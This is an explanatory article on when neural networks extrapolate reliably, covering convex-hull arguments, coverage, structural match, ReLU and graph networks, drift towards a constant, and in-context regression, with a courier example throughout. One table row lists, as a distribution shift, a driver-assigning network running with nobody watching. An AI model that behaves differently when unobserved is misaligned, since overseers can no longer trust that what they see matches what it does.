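# When neural networks extrapolate reliably beyond their training data

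## What extrapolation is and which conditions have been proposed for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers fit the weights to a set of examples and then use the resulting function on inputs that were not in the set. Extrapolation is using the function on inputs of a kind the examples could not have included, such as larger values, longer texts or data from another country. Some networks still give correct answers on such inputs, while others fail badly, often with no outward sign. Researchers have proposed several conditions that might predict which networks will succeed. All of these conditions depend on what counts as "outside the data", which is not obvious.

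### Training, testing and the source of the data

A courier company might train a neural network to predict how long a delivery will take, using records of 50,000 van trips in one city. Each record lists the features of a trip (distance, hour of day, rainfall, number of stops) and the minutes it took. The network's weights start out random. In each round of training, the network predicts times for some trips from their features, a formula called the loss measures how far off the predictions are, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After many thousands of rounds, the predictions are close to the recorded times. The company then tests the network on trips it held back from training, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorizing them.

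The trips come from a particular city, with its own customers and weather. The training distribution describes how likely this source is to produce each kind of trip. For example, a 4 km trip at noon is common, while a 9 km trip at three in the morning is rare. The support of the distribution is the set of trips it can produce. If the company refuses orders beyond 10 km, a 30 km trip is outside the support, but a 9.9 km trip is inside it even if no record contains one. A new trip from the same source is in-distribution (ID), and a trip from any other source is out-of-distribution (OOD).

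The label "out-of-distribution" covers both mild and severe changes in the data. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, describes a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution for this system, but requests from ordinary users are out-of-distribution, even if the only difference is that some words appear more often. Such a change in frequencies is much milder than an input the training source could never have produced. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested the two separately, using networks that had to write a short arithmetic program to reproduce 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. When only the frequencies of the programs changed, a more varied training sample raised the share of programs that were right on the first attempt from about 10% to about 19%. The other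 experiment trained networks on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of the collection and tested them on the outer 20%. Performance fell by more than 30% when the outer programs were new in structure.

In the strict sense, extrapolation means only prediction outside the support. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines a network's extrapolation error as its average loss over a chosen distribution of inputs outside the support. The error therefore depends on which distribution is chosen. The same courier network might have a small extrapolation error on trips of 10 to 12 km and an enormous one on trips of 10 to 500 km.

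The records do not determine what happens at 30 km, since any finite set of data fits many different functions. One function continues at three minutes per kilometre, another flattens out after 10 km, and both match every record. The network's architecture, input format and training method determine which function it learns, and together they are called its inductive bias. A flexible network can fit almost anything where it has data, but *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that it behaves arbitrarily wherever information is missing. Arjovsky goes further and calls out-of-distribution generalization unsolvable without assumptions about the task.

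### Why nearly every new input lies outside the data

An older, geometric definition of extrapolation gives a strange result. Each trip is a point, with one coordinate per feature. The convex hull of the records is the smallest region without dents that contains all these points. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. Predicting for a trip inside the hull counts as interpolation, and predicting for one outside it counts as extrapolation. With one or two features, this definition matches common sense.

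With many features it stops doing so. If each trip has 100 unrelated features and the company has 100 records, a new trip has 2 chances in 101 of setting a new high or low on any one feature. The chance that it sets none across all 100 features is (99/101)^100, or about 14%. With a million records, a new trip would almost never set a new high or low on even one feature, but it could still lie outside the hull, which is much tighter than the ranges of the individual features. A trip is outside the hull whenever *any* weighted sum of its features (such as twice the distance plus the rainfall minus the hour) is higher than for every trip on record. With 100 features there is a vast choice of such sums, and the trip has to exceed all the recorded trips on only one of them.

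For independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid (1992), in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, proved that the number of records needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of features. With d features, the threshold is about 2.136^d points. Well below it, the convex hull of the points contains almost none of the space, and well above it, almost all. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, so the formula is only a guide for small d, but it gives roughly 2,000 records for 10 features and 4 million for 20. For 100 features it gives about 10^33. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates the same problem with the fact that high-dimensional volume is concentrated near the boundary. Removing a layer 0.05 thick from every face of a unit cube removes 19% of the area in two dimensions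 and 99.997% of the volume in 100 dimensions.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) found in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the problem persists even when data are unevenly spread and vary in only a few meaningful ways, as images do. The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, even if the data lie along a single winding curve. The researchers also examined the 512 internal features that a standard image network computes from each picture in ImageNet, a collection of about a million training photographs. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. This fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

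Yet by the hull definition, image networks extrapolate on nearly every test image and still get most of them right, so the definition cannot separate safe predictions from unsafe ones. Balestriero and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for a better definition. The hull definition also does not measure how far outside the hull an input lies. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds image test samples outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as limited.

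The argument is still used, sometimes with an error. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites it to motivate methods that predict outside the support, but the argument is about the hull. The hull depends on a finite sample, while the support is a property of the source, so a point can be inside either one and outside the other. An ordinary trip next Tuesday is inside the support and, given enough features, almost certainly outside the hull. If the company had only ever driven trips of 1 to 4 km and 8 to 10 km, a 6 km trip could be inside the hull but outside the support.

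Distance from the training data is also a poor substitute. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) studies a periodic function whose training data cover 0.61 of one period. Many test points lie far from the data, but shifting by whole periods brings 56.3% of them into the range the data cover. The paper reports that a formula with the periodicity built in predicts the values at these points with an error of about 10^-16. A detector based on distance to the nearest training example rejects them all. In the courier example, a trip 400 days after the last record is far from the data in time, but it is nothing new if traffic simply repeats every week.

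### What can change

The workable approach is to name the factor that changes, state which of its values the training data covered, and ask about values beyond those. The changes that researchers have studied would look like this for the courier company.

| What changes | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Wider range | trips up to 10 km | a 30 km trip |
| New task | sample trips from many vans, from which the network infers each van's pace | sample trips from a cargo bicycle |
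| New combination | night trips and snow trips, never both at once | a night trip in snow |
| Longer input | routes with up to 5 stops | a route with 40 stops |
| New source | records from one city | records from another city |
| Harder problem | ordering stops with no deadlines | ordering the same number of stops with conflicting deadlines |
| Rarer event | ten ordinary years | a flood that comes once in a century |
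| New situation | a network that assigns drivers while a dispatcher watches | the same network with nobody watching |

These cases overlap, and not all of them leave the support. The city's weather could always have produced the flood, so it lies within the support even though ten years of records don't include one. A second city may differ mostly in how often each kind of trip occurs. A 40-stop route is usually harder than a 5-stop route as well as longer, so an experimenter has to hold difficulty fixed to show that length caused a failure.

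### Two meanings of "reliable"

For the 30 km order, the company could want the right number of minutes, or it could settle for a network that fails predictably and without doing damage when it has no good answer, for instance by passing the order to a human. People use "reliable" for both. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter in the framework of the US standards institute NIST, includes both in its account of robustness. It says a system should maintain its performance under varied circumstances and should also minimize potential harm to people in unexpected settings.

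Accuracy scores measure only the first. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a system that always fails on the same known tasks can have the same score as one that fails at random. They split reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how bad a failure can get. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

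A network's outputs can be predictable far from its training data without being accurate. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images and texts moved further from the training data, network outputs often drifted towards a constant value, close to the best single answer one could give without looking at the input. Whether this drift is harmless depends on the constant. In one test with ten image classes, a network predicted the reward for each possible answer, which was +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing blindly earns −3.5 on average, so the drift led the network to decline more often as the images got noisier. A classifier trained only to name the class almost never declined. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered on purpose to fool the network,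 and they do not claim to know when the drift can be relied on.

Extrapolation can also fail without a clear warning. In the repeating-function experiment, the function stays between −1 and 1, yet a group of six networks was off by more than 4 on average on the distant points. Disagreement within such a group is commonly used to measure uncertainty, but *Exactness at Inference* reports that the disagreement was only about a quarter of the actual error.

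### The three proposed conditions

The conditions that recur in the research are mostly about right answers, reliability in the first sense.

One proposed condition is coverage, which means that the training data must reach enough of the space of possible inputs, tasks or combinations. A large dataset can cover very little if its examples are nearly identical, so researchers distinguish data diversity from the amount of data. They measure coverage by the number of distinct tasks, the share of possible combinations present, or the distance from a test item to the training items. Xu and colleagues study missing combinations. If a photo collection shows camels only in deserts, for example, the network may make mistakes on camels against other backgrounds. Some researchers report a diversity threshold above which networks begin to succeed outside the training distribution. In the setting of *From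 Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), sufficiently diverse data steer the network away from a shortcut, meaning a rule that works only on the training distribution, even though the shortcut gets every training example right.

In-distribution accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure, since it needs only the held-back trips. The idea is that a network with almost no error on familiar data has probably found the real rule, or something near enough to carry over. A standard type of theorem gives this some backing. In the form that Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, set out, it reads

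OOD error ≤ C × (ID error + D),

where C is a constant and D measures how far apart the two distributions are, usually by how far one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. For small shifts this is a real guarantee. But D grows quickly with the number of features. Stretch the range of 100 features by 10% each and D is already of order 1, comparable to the whole original range of a feature. Further training can push the ID error to zero and D stays where it was.

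The remaining condition is matching structure, which means that the network's inductive bias has to fit the problem. A courier network that estimates the time for each leg of a route and then adds up the times has addition built in, so a 40-stop route only requires more adding. Xu and colleagues propose a general version, in which a network extrapolates well if its architecture or input format already contains the problem's nonlinear steps and it only has to learn nearly linear ones. There is no scale for measuring how well the structure matches. Researchers usually train two networks that differ in one component on the same data and compare them outside the support, or they check whether a network's computation agrees with the known rule. *Exactness at Inference* defends the strictest form of the condition, that the network must compute the true mechanism exactly.

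A condition could be necessary for reliable extrapolation, sufficient for it, both or neither. A single network that extrapolates reliably from narrow data would show that coverage is not necessary, and a single network that fails despite coverage would show that it is not sufficient. Conditions can also be sufficient only in combination. For example, Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized two-layer network of infinite width converges to the true function everywhere as the number of training examples grows, if that function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin.

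Adcock and colleagues prove another, this time for very smooth functions, and it says how far one may go. Training inputs run from −1 to 1 in every variable and test inputs from −ω to ω. Let B be the total roughness of the function over all its variables, ε a fixed allowance, and p a number between 0 and 1, where smaller values mean faster learning. Provided the roughness also dies away fast enough from one variable to the next, the error outside the training range shrinks towards zero with more noise-free data whenever

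(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) × B < ε, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

At p = ½, B must stay below about ε/2.8 for a range 10% wider and below about ε/51 for a range twice as wide. The theorem holds for a specially constructed family of networks, not for arbitrary networks.

If "enough" coverage means whatever amount turned out to work, then coverage is necessary and sufficient by definition and predicts nothing. A structure declared a match only after the network has succeeded predicts nothing either. Researchers can test coverage or accuracy properly only if they set the required level beforehand. To test structure, they have to know something about the problem itself, which in the courier's case is that the times of the separate legs add up.

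## Small networks fitted to known functions

When the experimenter chooses the true function, the right answer is known at any distance from the training data, and errors in the data can't explain a failure. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) started with the sine wave in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on 128 noise-free points of sin(x) between −π and π, one full period. They then tested it on the next period, from π to 3π.

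Over the training window, a polynomial of degree 9 is almost the same curve:

sin(x) ≈ x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

The two never differ by more than 0.007 there. By 3π the sine has returned to 0, while the polynomial has reached about 796.

The researchers trained the network once on raw values of x and once on the same values recoded as the pair (sin x, cos x). They also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others, and TimesFM, which continues time series. The errors below are the average miss as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 100%.

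| Model | Input | Error inside the window | Error on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | (sin x, cos x) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | past values only | – | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | past values with sin x and cos x | – | 1.0% |

In-distribution accuracy does not reveal the difference between the first two rows. The recoding works because it maps x and x + 2π to the same pair of numbers, which is a point on a circle. The training window already covers the whole circle, so every test input falls among the training inputs. The recoding also makes the task much easier, because the first number of the pair is the answer.

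TimesFM continued the sine wave without this help, with an error of 9.5%, evidently because its pretraining had biased it toward waves. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of the polynomial over the same window, it continued those as a sine wave too, with an error of 99.8%. SINDy, a method that fits polynomials, had the opposite bias. Its error was 0.0% on the polynomial and above 9,999% on the sine.

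### When data inside the window can decide

Many functions fit the same records, as the courier example showed. Aguilar and colleagues put a number on how hard it is to choose between two of them. Suppose the candidates differ by at most ε inside the window (as a root-mean-square average), and there are n examples whose values carry random normal noise of typical size σ. A test is any rule that looks at these examples and names one candidate, whether by training loss, by error on held-back examples or in some other way. Their Proposition 1 states that for at least one of the two candidates, the test names it correctly with probability no higher than

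Φ(√n × ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The words "at least one" are needed because a rule that always answers "sine" is never wrong when the truth is a sine.

The expression in brackets compares signal with noise. Each example reveals a gap of about ε, and n examples together give a signal of √n × ε. If ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, then with 100 examples the expression is 10 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. With 10,000 examples it is 100 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 5, and Φ(5) is 0.9999997, so the proposition no longer rules anything out. The ceiling passes 95% at about 1,080 examples.

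More data from the same window can therefore show which candidate is correct, provided that the candidates differ there. If they agree exactly inside the window, as the sine does with a curve that follows it up to π and is flat afterwards, ε is 0 and the ceiling stays at 50% for any n. Assuming that the true function is smooth doesn't help much, because smooth functions can also agree closely on a window and diverge beyond it, as the sine and the polynomial do.

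The proposition does not explain why the sine network failed. Its training data had no noise, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous in that case. Anyone who knew that the true function was either the sine or the polynomial could have used the 128 points to tell which. But gradient descent was not limited to those two candidates. It reached one of countless functions that fit the points, and nothing in the loss favoured a periodic one.

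### A strip of data past the boundary

A few examples from just outside the window can distinguish the candidates better than many from inside it, because the candidates start to separate at the boundary. If the gap between them grows by r for each unit of x past the boundary, the root-mean-square gap over a strip of width δ is rδ/√3. With r = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.058, nearly six times the gap inside the window in the example above. With 25 examples from the strip and the same noise, the best test picks the right candidate with probability Φ(5 × 0.058 / 0.2), or about 93%, compared with at most 69% for the 100 examples from inside the window.

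Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among four candidate models of noisy sine data from −π to 0. The candidates were a fit on (sin x, cos x), polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to score the candidates, correctly chose the (sin x, cos x) fit in 244 of 300 runs and chose a polynomial in the rest. Scoring the candidates on data from 0 to π, a strip beyond the training window and equally wide, gave the right choice in all 300 runs. With 100 examples in a strip 5% as wide as the window, the success rate was 90%. At about 1% it was 72%, lower than cross-validation's 81%.

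The strip also tests a curve only as far as the strip extends. A curve that follows the sine up to 2π and then goes flat would pass any test that stops before 2π. The method also chooses from a list of candidates, which has to include the right one.

### Right features can still fail

Aguilar and colleagues say that correct features are necessary but not sufficient. They add that the model must be able to express what remains to be learned once the features are in place, and that the training data must cover the recoded inputs.

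An experiment with y = x² shows the first of these. The training inputs ran from 1 to 2 and the test inputs from 2 to 10. Taking logarithms gives log y = 2 log x, which is a straight line. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2% on the test inputs. The network, given the same logarithms, had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than the 85.1% it had without them. The logarithms made the relationship straight, but the test inputs were still outside the training range, and this network's units level off for large inputs. The sine recoding had removed the need to go outside that range.

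To study coverage, the researchers used targets that depend on several angles, each correctly recoded as a sine and a cosine. They measured R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, on inputs shifted by a full period. With four angles, R² was 0.66 after training on 256 examples and 0.99 after training on 625. With 81 examples it was negative, so always predicting the average would have been better. With six angles, reaching 0.99 took 15,625 examples. The number of examples needed grew roughly as 4 or 5 to the power of the number of angles, so covering many dimensions takes a lot of data even with perfect features.

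In those runs, accuracy was nearly identical inside and outside the window, because the recoding makes the two the same problem. In-distribution accuracy is then a reliable guide to accuracy outside the window, but it can be misleading when the features are slightly wrong. In a two-angle test, recoding with a frequency 10% too low gave a *smaller* error inside the window than the correct frequency did (0.004 against 0.008), but a much larger error outside it (0.258 against 0.008). Recoding only some of the angles can also increase the error. When the target multiplied four angles together, recoding one, two or three of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for no recoding.

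The claim that the right structure is necessary is harder to test. The researchers say that architecture, pretraining or input format can supply this structure implicitly, and TimesFM's 8.9% counts as an example. If any success can be attributed to structure hidden in the pretraining, no success could show that structure was unnecessary. The claim can be tested in the sine experiments because the right recoding was known before training.

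### Straight lines beyond the data

Xu and colleagues analysed networks of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a single input, each unit contributes a line with one bend. Beyond the last bend in either direction, the network's output follows a straight line.

This is true of any ReLU network, but it doesn't establish where the last bend is. Theorem 1 shows that as an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the network's output along that direction approaches a constant, and that a distance proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the slope within ε of it. The constant depends on the direction and the training data. In experiments the slope settled almost immediately. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range,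 and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.

So outside its training data, a ReLU network can only match functions that are nearly straight along every ray from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* uses the example of networks trained on x² between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly as 6x − 9. This gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 1,191 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. A network with sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, gave about 1,100 at x = 200. A ReLU network trained on both sides of the bend in |x| extrapolates with essentially no error, because |x| consists of two straight pieces.

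Xu and colleagues found the same division for functions with more inputs. Outside the training range, their networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, but succeeded on linear functions. With suitable settings, they also succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along each ray from the origin.

A ReLU network can extrapolate wrongly even when the target is linear. Suppose the target is y = 2x and all the training inputs are positive. A single ReLU unit that outputs 2x for positive x and 0 for negative x fits every example but is wrong for every negative input. Linear regression can't make this mistake because it uses the same slope on both sides of zero. It can recover a linear function of d inputs from d well-chosen examples. Lemma 1 shows that a ReLU network can do so from 2d examples, with one along each of d perpendicular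 directions and one opposite each of those. With two inputs, the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) determine the network's predictions on the entire plane.

Training examples can't be chosen this precisely in practice, so Theorem 2, the convergence result mentioned earlier, allows random ones. It requires the support of the training distribution to contain a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. The cube can be any size, because the condition concerns the directions the data cover, not how far out they reach.

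Xu and colleagues tested the condition by removing directions from the training data. In some tests they fixed one input at a constant value, and in others they restricted some inputs to only positive or only negative values. Networks of different depths and widths then made much larger errors outside the training range than when the data covered all directions. The courier's records would fail the condition as they stand, because distances, rainfall and numbers of stops are never negative. Subtracting the average from each feature and from the delivery times, a routine step, would put the origin in the middle of the data, but it would not help with a feature that never varied.

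Besides two layers and infinite width, the proofs assume random starting weights on a particular scale, infinitely small steps of gradient descent, squared loss and exact training values. Under these assumptions, training is equivalent to a simpler method that mathematicians can analyse directly, which predicts from fixed similarity scores between the new input and the training examples. Ordinary finite networks behaved the same way in the experiments, so the assumptions seem to matter more for the proof than for the result. The choice of unit does affect extrapolation. Networks with tanh units, which level off like sigmoids, extrapolated a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but not the other functions. Two-layer networks of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic function, but four-layer ones failed because the extra layers produce higher powers.

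### Building the nonlinear step into a graph network

Some networks handle shortest-path problems on graphs larger than any in training, which is surprising if plain networks can extrapolate little more than straight lines. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as road junctions and the roads between them. A graph network keeps a list of numbers for each node. In each round, a small ordinary network processes each node's numbers together with those of each neighbour, and the graph network combines the results, usually by adding them.

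The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths in similar rounds. The new distance to a junction is

the minimum, over all neighbours, of (the neighbour's distance + the length of the connecting road).

For example, a junction might have two neighbours, one 7 km from the depot by the best route so far and 2 km from the junction, and the other 4 km from the depot and 6 km from the junction. The candidate distances are 9 km and 10 km, so the junction's new distance from the depot is 9 km. Adding the distances is linear, and taking the minimum is the only nonlinear step.

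Xu and colleagues argue that this explains the success. When a graph network combines its neighbours by taking the minimum, the small network inside it only has to learn to add two numbers, which a ReLU network can extrapolate. When the graph network adds up its neighbours instead, the small network has to reproduce the effect of the minimum, and Theorem 1 suggests that it will get this wrong outside the training range. In tests on graphs with new sizes, shapes and road lengths, the networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well and those that added up their neighbours did not.

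They proved the idea in one simple case, finding the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has. Graph networks that add cannot extrapolate on this task. Networks that take a maximum at the end can learn it exactly, under the same idealized assumptions as before, if the training graphs are varied enough. The graphs are not varied enough if they all have the same largest number of connections, as rings do, since every node in a ring has two. In experiments, networks with the maximum built in still had higher errors when trained only on rings or ladders than when trained on trees or general graphs.

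For shortest paths, a different kind of variety helped. Errors were lowest when the training graphs had a medium number of edges, and higher when they were very sparse or very dense. Training data therefore has to be diverse in whatever respect the remaining learning problem depends on, which can change from one task to the next.

The nonlinear step can also be computed beforehand and supplied as input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a plain graph network has to learn how the force weakens with distance, and it fails for unfamiliar masses and distances. Xu and colleagues computed the force term from the masses and positions and attached it to each edge. This added no information, but extrapolation improved because the network had only linear steps left to learn. In all these tasks, built-in structure made much less difference inside the training range, so ordinary test scores would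 have given little reason to prefer it. Each design also relied on already knowing most of the algorithm or physical law.

### Drift towards a constant

Straight-line growth is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' finding that predictions move towards a constant, the best single answer for all inputs, as inputs become less familiar. They found this in networks trained on eight datasets and tested on shifted data, including corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renderings of familiar objects, altered pictures of faces, and Amazon reviews from a different source. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training set. Predictions were closer to the constant when the model could do this more easily.

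The constant depends on the loss. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, it is the share of each class in the training data. For a network that predicts a value and its uncertainty, it is an average value with a large uncertainty. In this second case, the predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became less like the training data, which rules out the explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

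Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers of networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Each layer multiplies its input features by a table of weights, then adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of familiar images lie mostly along those. The features of a rotated digit or a noisy photograph lie partly along other directions, so the multiplication shrinks them. This shrinkage accumulates over the layers until the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers removed the input's contribution at a late layer and kept the biases, the output was close to the best constant.

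They also proved parts of this for a simplified type of ReLU network, in which an unfamiliar input keeps a large output only if its features stay within a very narrow set of directions at every layer. Their analysis ties the final bias to the labels of the training examples that the network separates least clearly. The bias therefore matches the best constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set; otherwise, outputs could drift toward a poor constant.

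Kang and colleagues used four image datasets to run the test described earlier, in which a network could decline to answer. They compared the network that predicts rewards with an ordinary classifier and with an ideal version that they had tuned on the shifted images. All three earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting network began to earn more than the classifier, and its rewards stayed closer to the ideal version's than to the classifier's.

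The arrangement depends on the class balance as well as on the rewards. With +1 for a right label and −4 for a wrong one, a network that always gives the same label earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, where p is that label's share of the training images, and this is positive when p exceeds 80%. If 90% of the training scans are healthy, the network would drift towards "healthy", with a predicted reward of 0.5, when it should be declining to answer. To prevent that, the designer would have to raise the penalty for a wrong label above 9.

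### How both patterns can hold

*Exactness at Inference* reconciles the two findings by pointing out that they apply to different kinds of network. Probabilities cannot grow without limit, and many image networks contain normalization layers that bound their internal values. A network that outputs an unrestricted number from a few inputs has neither limit, and it continues its last straight piece indefinitely.

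The inputs also differ. Xu and colleagues increase the size of the input while keeping its direction fixed. A sketch or a noisy photograph has pixel values in the same range as the training images but in a different arrangement, so the input's direction changes and its size hardly does. The proofs of Kang and colleagues also assume inputs of limited size. Both patterns can therefore occur in the same network. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, multiplying every pixel by ten multiplies the output by ten, while an unfamiliar image of ordinary brightness can produce an output near zero.

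The sine network, which had one input and no normalization, neither grew along a straight line nor settled at the best constant. Its tanh units made it level off, but at a value that scored 155.9%. Ignoring the input and always predicting 0, the best constant for a full period of a sine, would have scored better, at 100%. Levelling off is therefore not evidence that a network has reached a safe default.

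*Exactness at Inference* says the drift is in some ways more dangerous than runaway growth, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling answer. That seems right for a courier network that predicts 35 minutes for every input.

### Whether the mechanism has to be exact

*Exactness at Inference* claims more generally that a system generalizes outside its training distribution only if what it computes there is "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that produced the data. Its parts and the ways they combine must correspond to those of the mechanism for every permitted input. The formula x² is equivalent to squaring, but a chain of short line segments fitted to x² is not, however small its error. The paper presents this as a criterion that accounts for the known successes and failures, and states that it is not a theorem.

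The best evidence that extrapolation depends on what a network can represent is the contrast between |x| and x². ReLU networks fit both well on the training data, but they extrapolate only |x|, which they can represent exactly. Because they fit both, a shortage of data or training is unlikely to explain the difference. Exact representation is still not enough for reliable extrapolation. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data show only three, nothing in the data determines where the other forty-seven should go.

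The earlier experiment with the repeating function sin(x² + y²) gave a similar result. A network with sine-shaped units reached a training loss between a sixth and a hundredth of a ReLU network's. But at distances from the centre not covered in training, its error was still 1.1 to 1.3, while always answering 0 would never be off by more than 1. The version that fitted the training data best was among the least accurate outside it. A program that searched through formulas recovered the function exactly, but only when sine was one of its permitted operations; otherwise it returned a wrong formula.

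The criterion also predicts large errors when a system chains many approximate steps. If each of 20 steps doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001, the final error can reach about 105. Exact steps avoid this because they introduce no error.

According to the paper, a counterexample would be a system that uses a fitted approximation for its answers and still agrees exactly, at any distance, with a mechanism that is not made of straight pieces. The recoded sine network of Aguilar and colleagues comes close. It has fitted weights and only approximates the sine, with an error of 0.3% both inside and outside the window. Because the recoded inputs repeat, the error would be no larger a thousand periods away, apart from rounding. The network is not a strict counterexample because its agreement is not exact. But most people would say that it extrapolates, and the headline claim that only exact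 representations extrapolate excludes it.

The paper's full definition rules out approximations only on inputs outside the region where they were fitted, and after recoding, every input lies on the circle that the training data covered. On this reading, the step that maps a new input into the region covered by training must be exact, but everything after it may be approximate. This narrower claim fits the evidence better. It also fits another experiment in the paper, in which networks computed the distance from a centre exactly and fitted only how the output depends on that distance. Their error was about 0.05 at both familiar and unseen angles. At unseen distances it was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for ordinary networks.

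Even the narrower claim is too strict for short distances. In the two-angle test, the error one period beyond the data was 0.55 without recoding, 0.05 when recoding used a frequency 2% too low, and 0.008 with the exact frequency. But the timing of the approximate version slips by another 2% of a cycle with each further period, so after 25 periods it is half a cycle off, with peaks where the troughs should be.

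## Transformers given regression tasks unlike those in training

Each network in those experiments learned a single function. A transformer can also learn to infer a different function from the examples in each input, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. Language models do it when a prompt contains a few solved problems followed by an unsolved one. The courier network that infers a van's pace from sample trips would work this way.

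Most experiments use linear regression. Each task is a hidden rule with one coefficient for each input feature. The output is found by multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding the results, sometimes with random noise. With coefficients 3 and −1, the input (2, 1) gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The transformer receives several inputs with their outputs, all following one rule, and predicts the output for another input. Because experimenters generate the tasks, they know which ones training covered and can change the tasks while keeping the same kind of inputs.

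*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) showed that transformers can fit a linear rule to examples in the prompt about as well as least squares, the standard method, when every training sequence has a new task. They also stayed fairly accurate on some unfamiliar inputs. In one test, the example inputs all shared one pattern of plus and minus signs, and the final input usually had another. After 40 examples the error was 0.004, above the usual 0.0006 but still small.

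### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited training to a fixed set of tasks. Each task had eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution, and each sequence held up to 16 examples with noisy outputs. They trained an eight-layer transformer on about 128 million sequences from the set, then tested it on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

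They compared the transformer's answers with those of two formulas. The first, the memorizing predictor, assumes that the hidden rule is one of the training tasks. It weights each task in proportion to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, and answers with the weighted average. No method does better on the training tasks. The second, ridge regression, does not use the training tasks. It is least squares with the coefficients pulled slightly towards zero, and no method does better on tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution.

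Suppose training contained only the rules y = x and y = 3x, and the input contains the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10). These follow y = 5x, so the correct answer for x = 3 is 15. The memorizing predictor puts practically all its weight on y = 3x, the nearer rule, and predicts 9. Ridge regression, with σ² = 0.25 as in the experiments, estimates a slope of 25/5.25, or about 4.8, and predicts 14.3.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the memorizing predictor, very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorizing predictor still failed.

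Raventós and colleagues located the diversity threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by adding training sequences without adding tasks. Just below the threshold, the extra sequences made the transformer behave more like the memorizing predictor and less like ridge regression, but above it they made the transformer behave more like ridge regression. So more data from the same tasks can make a network worse at new tasks if it is trained on too few.

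The threshold rose to roughly 32,000 tasks with 16 coefficients and 65,000 with 32, or about 2,000 tasks per coefficient, whereas the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while widening the network's internal representation from 128 to 1,024 numbers had no visible effect. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) derives a similar transition for linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer. In that model, the transition comes when the number of training tasks equals the number of dimensions in which they vary. This threshold is also proportional to the dimension, but it would be only 8 tasks for eight coefficients.

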